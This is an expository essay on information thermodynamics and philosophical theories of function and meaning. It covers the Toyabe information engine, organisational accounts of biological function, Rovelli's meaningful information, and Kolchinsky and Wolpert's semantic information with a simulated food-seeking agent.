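Toyabe and colleagues used a particle made of joined polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, and fixed it to a glass surface at one point so that it could only rotate. Electric fields acted on it like a spiral staircase. The steps were low enough that random motion occasionally carried the particle up one, though it more often went down. A camera and a computer measured its angle every 44 milliseconds. If the angle was in a certain range, the computer shifted the steps 1.1 milliseconds after the measurement, so that the particle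 tended to move up rather than slip back. With these shifts the particle climbed, but it went down when the computer responded too late.

The particle was in the chosen range in 5.9% of the measurements, so each measurement supplied 0.22 natural units of information, or 0.32 bits. On average, the particle gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on it, which is 28% of the maximum. The second law still held, because the camera and computer used far more energy than the particle gained. According to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025), researchers have since aimed to build engines with more power or higher efficiency.

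Free energy can also be defined as a distance from equilibrium. For a system in contact with a single heat bath, the extra free energy it has because it is out of equilibrium is

kT · D(p ‖ p_eq)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural units, p gives the actual probabilities of the system's states, and p_eq gives their probabilities at equilibrium. In Szilard's box, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.5 for each side. If the demon knows that the molecule is on the left, the probabilities are 1 and 0, the divergence is ln 2, and the extra free energy is kT ln 2. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives the 0.37 kT of the unreliable demon.

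This measure doesn't work for every system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, give the example of a Bénard cell, a layer of fluid between a hot surface and a cold one, in which a steady pattern of currents forms. Heat constantly flows through the fluid, so it has no equilibrium state to measure the distance from. Living things also exchange energy and matter with their surroundings, so the same problem can arise for them.

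### Memory that doesn't help prediction

Landauer's principle concerns the deliberate erasure of a memory. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found a cost for anything that responds to a changing environment, whether or not anybody built it as a memory. Let x be a signal from the environment, such as the strength of a force on a molecule, and let s be the state of the system that responds to it. The system's memory at time t is the mutual information between its state and the current signal. Its predictive power is the mutual information between the same state and the *next* signal. When the signal changes, the average work lost is

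⟨W_lost⟩ = kT [I(sₜ; xₜ) − I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁)]

Still and colleagues call the difference in brackets "useless nostalgia". A correlation between a system and its environment could be used to extract work, as Szilard's demon does. When the environment changes unpredictably, part of the correlation disappears and can no longer be used this way.

For example, suppose a signal is up as often as it is down, and the system's state almost always matches it. The system then has about 1 bit of memory, but the loss depends on how steady the signal is.

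| Chance that the signal stays the same | Predictive power | Useless memory | Average work lost per step at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The system also loses free energy as it adjusts to the new signal, so the loss from useless memory is only a lower limit on the total loss. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) finds that the limit is tight when the system adjusts quickly and the signal affects it strongly.

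It is tempting to conclude that physics favours systems that predict their environment, and perhaps even that the predictive part of a memory is the meaningful part. But Still and colleagues assumed that the system has no effect on the signal. Animals act, and what they do affects what they perceive next. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, studied this case. In each round, an agent with a memory M receives a physical object that carries a symbol S, changes the symbol to A, and passes the object back to the environment. On average, the most work it can extract per round is

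H(A|M) − H(S|M), in units of kT ln 2

The agent extracts work by turning orderly symbols into disorderly ones, much as a compressed gas does work by expanding. The work capacity of an environment is the highest average work per round that any agent could extract from it.

If agents' actions don't affect the symbols they receive later, the most efficient agents predict those symbols and send out random ones that they don't remember. Suppose 1 is always followed by 0, and 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. The best agent can then extract one-third of kT ln 2 per round, but only if it remembers the last symbol.

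The result changes if the agent's actions affect what it receives. Suppose that sending 0 guarantees that the agent will receive 0 next, while sending 1 makes the next symbol random. To predict as well as possible, the agent must remember what it sent. But then its memory leaves no uncertainty about that symbol, so H(A|M) is zero and the agent can't extract any work. The most efficient agent randomly sends 0 about 71% of the time and forgets what it sent. It extracts 0.27 × kT ln 2 per round. Fiderer and colleagues proved that in this environment no agent that predicts as well as its memory allows can be the most efficient, however large its memory. Energy efficiency therefore can't be a general test of which information is meaningful.

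### The same price for every bit

None of these energy requirements depends on what the information is about or whether it is true. Erasing a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy whether it recorded the position of a molecule, the presence of an eagle or the toss of a coin. If the demon recorded the molecule as being in the wrong half, erasing that record takes no less energy than erasing a correct one.

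The work that can be extracted using information depends on which system the information is about. A record of one molecule's position doesn't help extract work from a molecule in another box. But this dependence only reflects which two things are correlated, which mutual information already captures. At 300 kelvin, the monkeys' 0.27 bits could yield at most about 8 × 10⁻²² joules of work, whether the troop calls when an eagle is present or when the sky is clear.

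How a system uses the information does make a difference. If the unreliable demon's engine is wired backwards, so that it moves the partition the wrong way after every measurement, the demon still has 0.53 bits about the molecule, but it loses at least 1.39 kT per cycle instead of gaining 0.37 kT. For a living thing, the stakes can be far higher than the energy the bit requires, because, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, the same information may bring an arbitrarily large benefit. A monkey that looks up in time may live for years because of one bit, though erasing that bit takes no more energy than erasing one about a passing cloud.

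## Function as self-maintenance far from equilibrium

The energy a bit requires doesn't depend on its content, but physics may still help explain content if it can explain what makes anything matter to a monkey. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to explain this from the fact that living things must keep working to stay alive.

A theory of content that allows for error needs a standard that a state can fail to meet. Correlation doesn't provide one, so such theories look for a notion of function that does. In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that a heart with an unstable rhythm is malfunctioning, while a planet with an unstable orbit is not, and concludes that something has a function only if it could malfunction.

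In theories based on natural selection, the standard comes from whatever earlier hearts or detectors did that made selection favour them, whereas in the theories in this section it comes from what a system is doing now.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, leaves the swamp and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise them, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing. If functions come from selection, Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, because Swampman has no ancestors.

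Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, uses a similar case from Millikan, in which a lion molecularly identical to one in the zoo suddenly comes into existence. The new lion's kidneys will filter blood exactly as the zoo lion's do. Bickhard infers that functions based on history make no difference to how an organism works. He adds that real organs raise the same problem. When an organ first does something useful, selection hasn't yet had time to favour it, so on a history-based account it has no function, even though its usefulness is why selection will favour it later.

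A selection theorist can accept all this. A perfect forgery may be physically identical to a genuine banknote and differ only in its origin. Similarly, a history of selection explains why zoo lions have kidneys, not what the kidneys will do next. But this reply is harder to accept for content. If Swampman jumps out of the way of a bus, we would like to say that it jumped because it saw the bus, just as we would of Davidson.

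Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that selection theories apply only to things that have undergone natural selection, so it isn't clear what they imply about protocells (simple precursors of living cells), organisms designed in a laboratory or non-living systems. They also object that these theories define meaning by a system's past, whereas they want a definition that depends only on how the system and its environment work. The first objection matters for the origin of life, because systems may have used information before natural selection began. The second mostly expresses a preference that selection theorists needn't share.

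### Things that have to keep going

The argument for finding functions in the present has five steps.

1. Some things persist without doing anything. An atom stays as it is unless enough energy hits it, and we can isolate it from its surroundings without harming it.
2. Other things exist only while energy or matter flows through them. A candle flame goes out if we seal it off.
3. Some of these help to keep up the flow. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts and vaporises wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste.
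4. The continued existence of such a system therefore depends partly on what it does, which gives us a standard for its activity that no observer has imposed.
5. Whatever helps the system to persist serves it, and a part that fails to make its contribution malfunctions.

García-Valdecasas likewise connects the norms of life with activity that counters the decay described by the second law of thermodynamics. The fourth step is the most contentious. A flame goes out if it cools too much, but a snow crystal also melts if it gets too warm, and nobody thinks the crystal has failed by melting. Defenders can answer that the crystal, unlike the flame, does nothing to maintain its temperature. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that going out is bad for a flame.

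Bickhard claims only that contributions are functional *relative to* persistence, not that persistence is good in itself, and a theory of content may not need more than that. But burning also uses up the wax, so we could equally rate the flame's activities by how much they hasten its end. The best reason to prefer persistence is that contributions to it help explain why the flame is still there. The flame exists partly because it draws in air, but not because it uses up wax it will need later.

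### From flame to bacterium

A candle flame can only burn, and it has no alternative if the wax runs out. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium that keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Both maintain themselves, but the bacterium also changes how it does so as conditions change, which Bickhard calls *recursive* self-maintenance. Hurricanes are more like the flame than the bacterium. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Physics of Life* that a hurricane may keep itself far from equilibrium without using any information about its surroundings.

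Bickhard thinks that representation begins with the bacterium's ability to switch. Swimming helps the bacterium only under certain conditions, such as when there is food ahead. By starting to swim, it *presupposes* those conditions, in the sense that swimming won't serve its function without them. The presupposition can be false. If a chemist adds a substance that affects the sugar sensor but has no food value, the bacterium swims towards it and, according to Bickhard's theory, makes a primitive error.

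On this view, content concerns what an organism can do next, not what caused its present state. A frog's eye may respond in the same way to a fly and a pellet, and Bickhard holds that this response only sorts the frog's surroundings into kinds. Content arises when the response sets up an expectation that flicking the tongue will lead to eating. More complex creatures link many such expectations. A child represents a toy block through the ways of looking at it and handling it, each of which can lead to the others. This pattern stays available when the block is in the toy box, but not if somebody burns the block.

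Bickhard also requires that organisms be able to detect some of their own errors, since otherwise they couldn't learn from them. He argues that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all make content depend on the organism's history or its relation to distant objects, neither of which the organism can access. A frog can't compare its internal state with the fly, but it can detect that the expected meal didn't follow.

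However, Bickhard's theory seems to contain two standards of error, a violated expectation and the absence of the conditions for success. By both standards, a monkey that looks up after a false alarm and sees an empty sky has made an error. The bacterium that swims towards the useless substance has a false presupposition, but everything inside it may go as expected until it starves. If error means a violated expectation, the bacterium hasn't made an error, and its expectations concern only its own future states, much like those of Crutchfield and Jurgens's observers. If error means that the conditions for success are absent, Bickhard's theory comes close to Millikan's and inherits the difficulty that success depends on countless conditions.

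### The organisational theory

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turn the idea of self-maintenance into a definition. A trait T of a system S with organisation O has a function if and only if:

- C1: T contributes to maintaining O.
- C2: O exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T.
- C3: S is organisationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

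The heart meets all three conditions. Pumping blood keeps the body alive, the body builds and maintains the heart, and the body also produces other organs that do other things. The first two conditions form a loop, which Mossio and colleagues call closure. Selection theories try to explain why hearts exist by what hearts do, and closure allows the same kind of explanation within a single organism.

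| Item | C1 | C2 | C3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart's pumping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Function |
| The oxygen somebody breathes | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but not a function |
| A flame's air current | Yes | Yes | No | Not a function |
| A heart that can't pump | No | Yes | Yes | Malfunction |
| The sound of a heartbeat | No | Yes | Yes | Irrelevant effect |

The third condition excludes flames, however many chemicals they contain, because all the reactions produce one structure, the flame itself. In a cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps substances at the right concentrations and DNA serves as a template for proteins. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a flame both vaporises wax and draws in air, which might seem to be two different contributions. Mossio and colleagues have to insist on counting structures rather than the things they do.

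A trait can also have several functions. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and supporting glasses may be a secondary function, because it contributes to a more complex way of staying alive. How often a contribution occurs does not affect whether it counts as a function.

The organisational theory differs from selection theories about organs that selection once favoured but that no longer do anything useful. On a selection theory these organs still have their function, but on the organisational theory they have lost it. Organs that have just become useful already have a function on the organisational theory, but not yet on a selection theory.

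Lightning produced Swampman's heart, so at first the heart doesn't fully meet C2. In a later paper, Mossio and colleagues say that we can observe a self-maintaining organisation only over time, and that the time needed depends on the organ, since people can go without eating for days but not without breathing. So Swampman's organs would gain functions soon after its creation, as its body began to maintain them. Functions would still depend on a history, but a short one that belongs to Swampman itself.

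### Constraints, work and reference

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon starts from constraints, which restrict how a process can develop. If we burn petrol in the open, its energy disperses in all directions. In an engine, the cylinder walls leave the hot gas only one way to expand, so it pushes a piston and does work. Making the cylinder also took work. Deacon proposes that function arises when a system does the work that renews its own constraints.

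He illustrates this with a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen.

1. Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other. On their own they would use up their raw materials and drift apart.
2. The reactions also produce molecules that assemble into closed shells wherever there are enough of them.
3. The shells therefore tend to form near the catalysts and enclose some of them, and the reactions stop when the materials inside run out.
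4. If a shell breaks open near fresh materials, the catalysts start working again and new shells form around them.

The catalysts supply molecules for the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts together. Deacon argues that each has a function because it helps preserve the constraints that make the cycle possible. Unlike a flame, a closed autogen needs no flow of energy. This gives Deacon's account an advantage over theories that require constant activity, since the parts of a dry seed may still have functions when the seed does almost nothing for years.

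Deacon explains reference in two stages. First, a signal can indicate something outside it because work done on it from outside has restricted the forms it could take. For example, a deer's hoof compresses snow that would otherwise have stayed level, so the shape of the snow reflects the deer. Second, this natural information is about something *for* a system only if the system uses it to preserve itself.

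Suppose molecules of raw material stick to an autogen's shell and weaken it. The shell will then tend to open where raw material is plentiful. On Deacon's view, the molecules on its surface indicate that the surroundings are suitable. If similar but useless molecules stick to it, the shell opens in the wrong place and the catalysts drift away, which looks like a mistake. But we could also say that the shell detects any molecule of a certain shape, in which case it has made no mistake. This is much like the question of whether a frog detects flies or black dots, and defining function by present self-maintenance instead of past selection doesn't settle it.

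### Organs of reproduction

Semen doesn't contribute to the survival of the man who produces it. It contributes to the existence of a child, but the child didn't produce it. It therefore meets C2 in the father and C1 in the child, but not both in either. The philosopher Craig Delancey argued in 2006 that we need two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain an individual and one for traits that produce new individuals.

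Wayne Christensen and Bickhard had treated species and lineages as larger systems that maintain themselves, and semen as serving the species. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, so it is hard to see as the same kind of system as an organism.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, defend a single definition without appealing to species. An organism constantly replaces its material and may change shape completely as it develops, but they count it as one organisation because each stage passes its organisation on to the next through a material connection. They argue that the same is true of parents and children, since part of a parent's body becomes part of the child's. Father and child together are then a single organisation that outlasts either of them, and semen helps to maintain it.

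Allowing an organisation to extend over several generations saves the definition, but it makes the theory more historical. A man's semen may then owe its function partly to what his father's semen did. Some critics conclude that the theory has become one of past effects, like its rivals. It would still differ from a selection theory, because a lineage can maintain itself without competing with others.

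Alarm calls may be harder for the theory to accommodate than semen. A monkey that calls may attract the eagle's attention while protecting neighbours that aren't its offspring. The listener clearly benefits from looking up, but if calling doesn't help the caller, then calling has a function under the theory only if the whole troop counts as a self-maintaining system.

### Circles that do harm

Some processes sustain themselves at the body's expense. In a panic attack, a person takes a racing heart as a sign of danger, and the resulting fear makes the heart race faster, which seems to confirm the danger. If a trait had a function whenever its effects helped it persist, the panicky interpretation would have a function. Saborido and colleagues use cancer to make a similar objection to theories that base function on a trait's ability to reproduce itself. In their own theory, a trait has a function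 only if it maintains the organisation of the whole body, which a tumour doesn't do.

*Against Organizational Functions* (Garson 2017) argues that organisational theories are still too liberal, and that three ways of restricting them fail. C1 seems open to this objection. Mossio and colleagues say that eyes have a function even though blind people survive, because a sighted person's particular way of staying alive depends on sight. But somebody with panic attacks may organise their life around avoiding crowds and lifts. That way of living depends on the attacks, so by the same reasoning the attacks have a function. Defenders could require that a trait improve a person's chances of survival, but they would then have to say what to compare those chances with.

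Function is relative to a system, as Dretske's information is relative to channel conditions. A tapeworm's hooks serve the tapeworm and harm its host. A tumour's blood supply similarly serves the tumour, if we count the tumour as a self-maintaining system. A theory of content therefore has to specify which system's survival counts.

### The heart that has stopped

A heart that has stopped pumping no longer contributes to anything. If its function is its contribution, it seems to have lost its function, and malfunctioning would be the same as having no function. The table illustrates the problem, since a heart that can't pump and the sound of a heartbeat meet the same conditions.

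Mossio and colleagues reply that functions belong to types of trait in a class of systems. Humans form such a class, and hearts contribute pumping to the most basic way humans can stay alive, so a human heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Bickhard instead distinguishes *serving* a function, which means contributing to the body, from *having* one, which means that other parts of the body depend on the contribution. The body can't distribute oxygen unless something pumps blood where the heart is, so the heart has the function of pumping even when it fails to serve it. Making sound isn't a function of the heart, because nothing in the body depends on the sound.

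Bickhard's reply seems better suited to a theory about the present. The appeal to types raises the question of why a lump of muscle that can't pump still counts as a heart, and the obvious answers are its descent and its resemblance to working hearts. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that the main theories that claim to do without history all rely on it somewhere. For example, the theory that defines a part's function by its role in a larger system needs history to explain dysfunction.

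Malfunctions also come in degrees. If every part functions as long as the body stays alive, death is the only possible malfunction. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later proposed that a part malfunctions when the body starts to switch from one way of maintaining itself to another and the part can't adjust. For example, the nervous system prepares the body to run from danger, but a coronary artery doesn't widen enough to carry the extra blood. Barandiaran objects that this leaves out an artery that is too narrow even at rest, and cases where the nervous system itself fails to respond to danger.

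Barandiaran's alternative begins with the variables that must stay within limits for an organism to survive, such as its blood sugar. In some states the organism is still alive but will die unless something changes. For each such state, the theory defines the smallest sustained change that would prevent death, and the test of a part is whether it works in that direction and fast enough. For example, if an animal will die unless its liver releases 10 units of sugar an hour, the liver passes only if it releases at least that much.

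| What the liver does | Barandiaran's classification |
|---|---|
| Releases 12 units an hour | Functions properly |
| Releases 6 units an hour | Subfunction: it helps, but too slowly |
| Absorbs 2 units an hour | Malfunction: it makes matters worse |
| Neither releases nor absorbs sugar | Nonfunction |

These distinctions don't require a comparison with other animals, but they don't explain why we would say that a liver has failed when it releases no sugar, and wouldn't say the same of a freckle. For that, we still need something like Bickhard's point that the rest of the body depends on the liver for sugar and doesn't depend on the freckle.

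That point is harder to apply to a single false alarm. No eagle is near, so nobody's survival depends on the call, and it may even waste the listeners' time. If the call still means that an eagle is near, it must get that meaning from how listeners use such calls in general, including the calls that have saved them.

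## Meaningful information as what keeps a system in existence

If an organ has a function because it helps keep an organism alive, perhaps a correlation has meaning for the same reason. Most correlations between a monkey and its surroundings don't affect how long it lives, but the correlation between alarm calls and eagles does. In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, Carlo Rovelli (2016) based a definition of meaningful information on this difference and presented it as an improvement on Dretske's work. Kolchinsky and Wolpert developed the same idea into a mathematical theory.

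### Shannon's correlations and Darwin's purposes

Rovelli, a theoretical physicist, takes from Shannon a notion of information that involves no minds and no messages. Suppose that system A can be in N_A different states and system B in N_B. If nothing connects them, the pair can be in N_A × N_B states. Often physics rules out some of these combinations and leaves only N_AB. The relative information that A and B have about each other is then

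I = log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB

For example, each end of a compass needle can be a north pole or a south pole, but the two ends can't be the same. That leaves two of the four combinations, so each end has 1 bit of information about the other. In simple cases like this, the formula agrees with Shannon's mutual information. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli makes the same point with two balls that can each be in either of two boxes, but are joined by a chain too short for them to be in different boxes.

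Relative information depends on what could happen as well as on what does. Two objects are correlated if each could have had another colour but the two would always have matched; both being red is not enough.

Rovelli admits that "correlation" would be a better name for this quantity. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on the essay, points out that Shannon defined a measure of information but never information itself. Correlations are also too common to count as meaning. The frequency of the light from hot metal depends on the metal's temperature, and a rope limits the distance between the two objects it connects, whether or not these correlations matter to anyone.

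Rovelli takes from Darwin the idea that natural selection explains purpose. But something can have a function without being about anything, as a snail's shell protects the snail without representing anything. Rovelli therefore combines natural selection with correlation. Organisms survive partly by exploiting correlations with their surroundings, and he counts those correlations as the meaningful ones.

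### Erasing a correlation

Rovelli's definition relies on a comparison. A living thing keeps its entropy well below the value it would have at equilibrium, and Rovelli treats death as the crossing of a threshold. Let P be the probability that the organism is above this threshold after a certain time. Now imagine erasing the correlation between some variable inside the organism and some variable outside it. Each variable takes each of its values as often as before, but the two no longer go together. Let P̃ be the probability of death in that case. The significance of the information is

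M = P̃ − P

The information is *directly meaningful* if M is not zero.

In the alarm call example, suppose a monkey looks up whenever it hears a call, and an eagle kills one in ten of the monkeys that fail to look up when it is near. An eagle comes during silence on 1% of occasions, so the monkey's risk of death is 0.1% per occasion. If we erase the correlation between calls and eagles, their frequencies stay the same, but 86.5% of the eagles now come during silence. The risk rises to 0.865%, so M is 0.765 percentage points.

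A newcomer from the troop that calls when the sky is clear looks up during silence and ignores calls. The mutual information between calls and eagles is still 0.27 bits, but the newcomer's risk is 0.9%, and erasing the correlation would lower it to 0.135%. M is therefore −0.765 percentage points. Unlike mutual information, M distinguishes a listener that uses the calls correctly from one that interprets them backwards.

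Rovelli's example is a bacterium that swims left or right depending on where its internal state indicates food. When food is scarce, erasing the correlation between that state and the food's location makes starvation more likely. When food is abundant, the bacterium will find food whichever way it swims, so M is zero. Rovelli still wants to call the information meaningful, because the ability to track food may save the bacterium on another occasion. He therefore adds that information is *indirectly* meaningful if erasing it would reduce the chance of acquiring other information that could be meaningful, possibly in a different context.

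Rovelli needs this addition to cover most of human life, since reading today's newspaper, for example, is unlikely to help anyone survive. But the addition is very permissive, because almost anything a person learns could someday help them learn something useful, and he doesn't say how likely this must be. He claims only to have supplied the first link in a chain that leads from physics to language and thought.

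The definition also gives a modest notion of truth. If one state of the bacterium makes it swim left, and swimming left helps when the food is on the left, then the state means that the food is on the left. If the food is on the right, this information is false. Rovelli compares this with judging a scientific theory by the success of its predictions.

### What makes something a signal

A ringing phone sets off a chain of physical causes, from vibrating air to firing nerves. Rovelli gives two conditions that make the ring a signal and not just another link in the chain. First, a different carrier could convey the information without much change to the rest of the process. A beep or a vibration would work as well as a ring, and life could have worked with two letters of the genetic code swapped. Second, the carrier is correlated with something else, and breaking that correlation could harm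 the organism.

The replacement condition excludes many things that matter to survival but are not signals. A lizard needs the warmth of sunlight itself, so no signal could replace it. The harm condition is harder to apply to a phone. Missing a call rarely injures anybody, so the ring presumably has only the indirect kind of meaning.

Rovelli says little about how the new notion improves on Dretske's. The clearest gains are that a correlation no longer has to be perfect, and that we can separate the few correlations that matter to an organism from the many that don't. Dretske had tried to do this with a period of learning, and later with functions. Treating information as physical isn't new, since Dretske also thought it was part of the world before there were minds.

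It is also odd that evolution appears in the title but not in the definition of M. P and P̃ depend on the organism's future, not on its origin. A bacterium that formed by accident a moment ago would have exactly as much directly meaningful information as an identical one with an ordinary history. Evolution explains why so many organisms respond correctly to useful correlations. In the Princeton seminars, Rovelli does include evolution in the condition, calling information meaningful if erasing it reduces the organism's Darwinian advantage.

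### A theory for any physical system

Rovelli based the definition on a simple model that Wolpert and Kolchinsky had presented at a conference in 2016. Two years later, Kolchinsky and Wolpert published the full theory, which leaves out evolution, applies to rocks as well as organisms, and measures how much of a correlation matters.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, and choose a timescale τ, such as a year.
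2. Specify how likely each combination of system and environment is at the start. This fixes the syntactic information, which in the basic version of the theory is the mutual information I(X₀;Y₀).
3. Let the system and its environment interact until time τ. Then measure the system's viability, a number that says how far it still exists as the system it is.
4. Return to the start, scramble some of the correlation, and let everything run again under the same physical laws.
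5. Compare the two viabilities.

Viability-based semantic information is the part of the syntactic information that causally affects viability. The comparison requires an intervention because a statistical link between information and survival could have another explanation. Healthy birds, for example, might remember more and live longer even if their memories were of no use to them. Scrambling leaves the birds as healthy as before and changes only whether their memories match their surroundings.

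### Viability as low entropy

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the system's Shannon entropy at time τ:

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

For an imagined group of many similar systems in similar surroundings, V is near its maximum of 0 if their states are still close together at time τ, and is a large negative number if the states have scattered widely.

The reason for this choice is that there are far more ways to be dead than to be alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, the number of ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium is about 2^46,000,000 times the number of arrangements that make a living one. If a system could be almost anywhere among its possible states, it is very unlikely to be in one of the few where it can keep itself going. They prove an approximate limit. If N is the number of possible states and N_v the much smaller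 number of viable ones, then

p(viable) ≲ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ N_v)

Suppose a system has 2^100 possible states, of which 2^20 are viable. If its entropy is 60 bits, its probability of being viable is at most about (100 − 60)/(100 − 20), or one half. At 90 bits, that probability is at most about one in eight.

Low entropy is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. A system certain to end up in a single dead state has the highest possible viability by this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its viability while turning into something else.

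Other measures avoid some of these problems. We could use the probability that the system is in a viable state, which is close to what Rovelli does, but we would need to know which states are viable, and nobody can list them for *E. coli*. Bartlett and colleagues mention the ability to avoid a death-like state from which the system doesn't return. Distance from equilibrium would be a natural choice, but it isn't defined for many systems through which energy flows. We have to choose a measure, but the rest of the theory works with any of these.

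### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

The simplest intervention scrambles the whole correlation. It replaces the actual starting probabilities with the product of the separate ones:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

The *value of information* is the viability that the system loses as a result:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = H(scrambled X_τ) − H(actual X_τ)

Three examples show what this quantity distinguishes.

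A rock may have many correlations with the field it lies in. But rocks last because they change slowly, so swapping them between fields at random would not make them more likely to crumble into dust within a year. The value of the information in these correlations is therefore close to zero.

Unlike a rock, a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy to last, from the warm sea to the cold air above. But if we swap hurricanes between different parts of the summertime Caribbean, each still has warm water below and cool air above, and an hour later it is about as strong as it would have been. The value of its information is therefore low, like the rock's. So being far from equilibrium isn't enough for meaning, and neither is the kind of self-maintenance a flame shows.

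Some birds hide food in the forest and remember where they put it. If we swap these birds between forests at random, they can't find their food and more of them die within a year, so their memories have a high value of information.

The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects the direction of food and swims the other way. Like the monkey that gets the calls backwards, it would do better if its internal state were unrelated to the food. They count this as the theory's version of misrepresentation. But a negative value shows that the way a system uses a correlation harms it overall, not that its state is false on a particular occasion.

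### Meaningful and meaningless bits

The value of information doesn't measure how much of the correlation produced that value. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places contains food, and also carries 1,000 bits of information about the shapes of clouds that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits reduces the animal's viability, but only the bit about the food is responsible.

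To find that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the correlation partially. They use a function φ that sorts the possible states of the environment into groups. The system can still respond differently to different groups, but no longer to different states within a group:

p̂(x₀|y₀) = p(x₀|φ(y₀))

If every environment has a group of its own, nothing changes. If all environments are in one group, the whole correlation disappears. Between these extremes there are many other groupings, and each preserves a certain amount of mutual information. (Information theorists call this kind of blurring coarse-graining.)

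For each amount R of preserved information, we can find the grouping that leaves the system with the highest viability. The *information/viability curve* plots these results:

D(R) = max V(φ), over all groupings φ that preserve R bits

The *optimal intervention* is the grouping that preserves the least information without changing the system's viability. Any further scrambling would change viability, so all the remaining information is meaningful. The other quantities follow from this intervention.

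| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Amount of semantic information, S | Mutual information that remains under the optimal intervention |
| Semantic efficiency, η | S / I(X₀;Y₀), which lies between 0 and 1 |
| Semantic content of a system state x₀ | p̂(y₀\|x₀) under the optimal intervention, for every environment y₀ |

In the example with the clouds, S is 1 bit and η is 1/1001. The content of the animal's state is that the food is in one of the two places and not the other. It includes nothing about the clouds beyond what was already likely.

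S is never negative, even when ΔV is, because S measures the amount of information that affects viability, whether that information raises or lowers it. A bacterium that swims away from food can therefore have as much semantic information as one that swims towards it.

Sometimes more than one intervention is optimal. Suppose an animal knows the location of two equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one. We can erase its information about either source without harm, but not about both. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such information redundant. Each optimal intervention then assigns a different content to the animal's state, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them.

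### The food-seeker

Kolchinsky and Wolpert tested the definitions on a simulated agent. It lives in a row of five locations, one of which, chosen uniformly at random, contains a single unit of food. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, with an internal target that matches the location of the food. At each step it moves towards its target. If it comes within one location of the food, it eats. Otherwise it gets hungrier, and after five steps without eating it is dead. There are many more ways of being dead than of being alive, so being dead has an internal entropy of 100 bits and being alive has none.

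The agent's target distinguishes five equally likely locations, so the syntactic information is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Much of this is useless. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, it is already within reach, and the agent eats it whatever its target is. The target matters only when the food is at one of the ends. The optimal intervention therefore puts locations 2, 3 and 4 in one group and leaves 1 and 5 separate. These groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic information is

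S = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

The semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

Other groupings either keep more information than the agent needs or make it miss some of the food. For example, if the agent can't distinguish locations 3, 4 and 5, it may have a target of 3 when the food is at location 5. It then stays where it is and starves. Working through the possible targets gives the following chances.

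| Locations the agent can tell apart | Information preserved | Chance of missing food it would otherwise reach |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| 1, from 2–4, from 5 | 1.37 bits | 0% |
| 1–2, from 3–5 | 0.97 bits | 7% |
| 1, from 2–5 | 0.72 bits | 10% |
| None | 0 bits | 24% |

When scrambling destroys all of the correlation, the agent loses 22.1 bits of viability, which is the value of the information. Scrambling makes the agent miss the food in a further 24% of cases, and death adds 100 bits of entropy, so this accounts for a loss of roughly 24 bits. The remaining terms, including uncertainty about the agent's position and hunger, lower the total slightly.

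The semantic content depends on the agent's target. If the target is 1, the content is that the food is certainly at location 1. If the target is 2, the content is only that the food is equally likely to be at location 2, 3 or 4. The agent's target distinguishes location 2 from 3 and 4, but this distinction doesn't affect whether the agent survives, so it isn't part of the content.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that moves away from its target. It has the same 2.32 bits of syntactic information and the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of the information is −13.7 bits.

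The value also depends heavily on the timescale. No agent can starve in the first few steps, and every agent eventually dies whether or not it found the food, because there is only one unit. The information therefore has high value only for a short period around the fifth step, and almost none much earlier or later.

### What a bit costs and what it is worth

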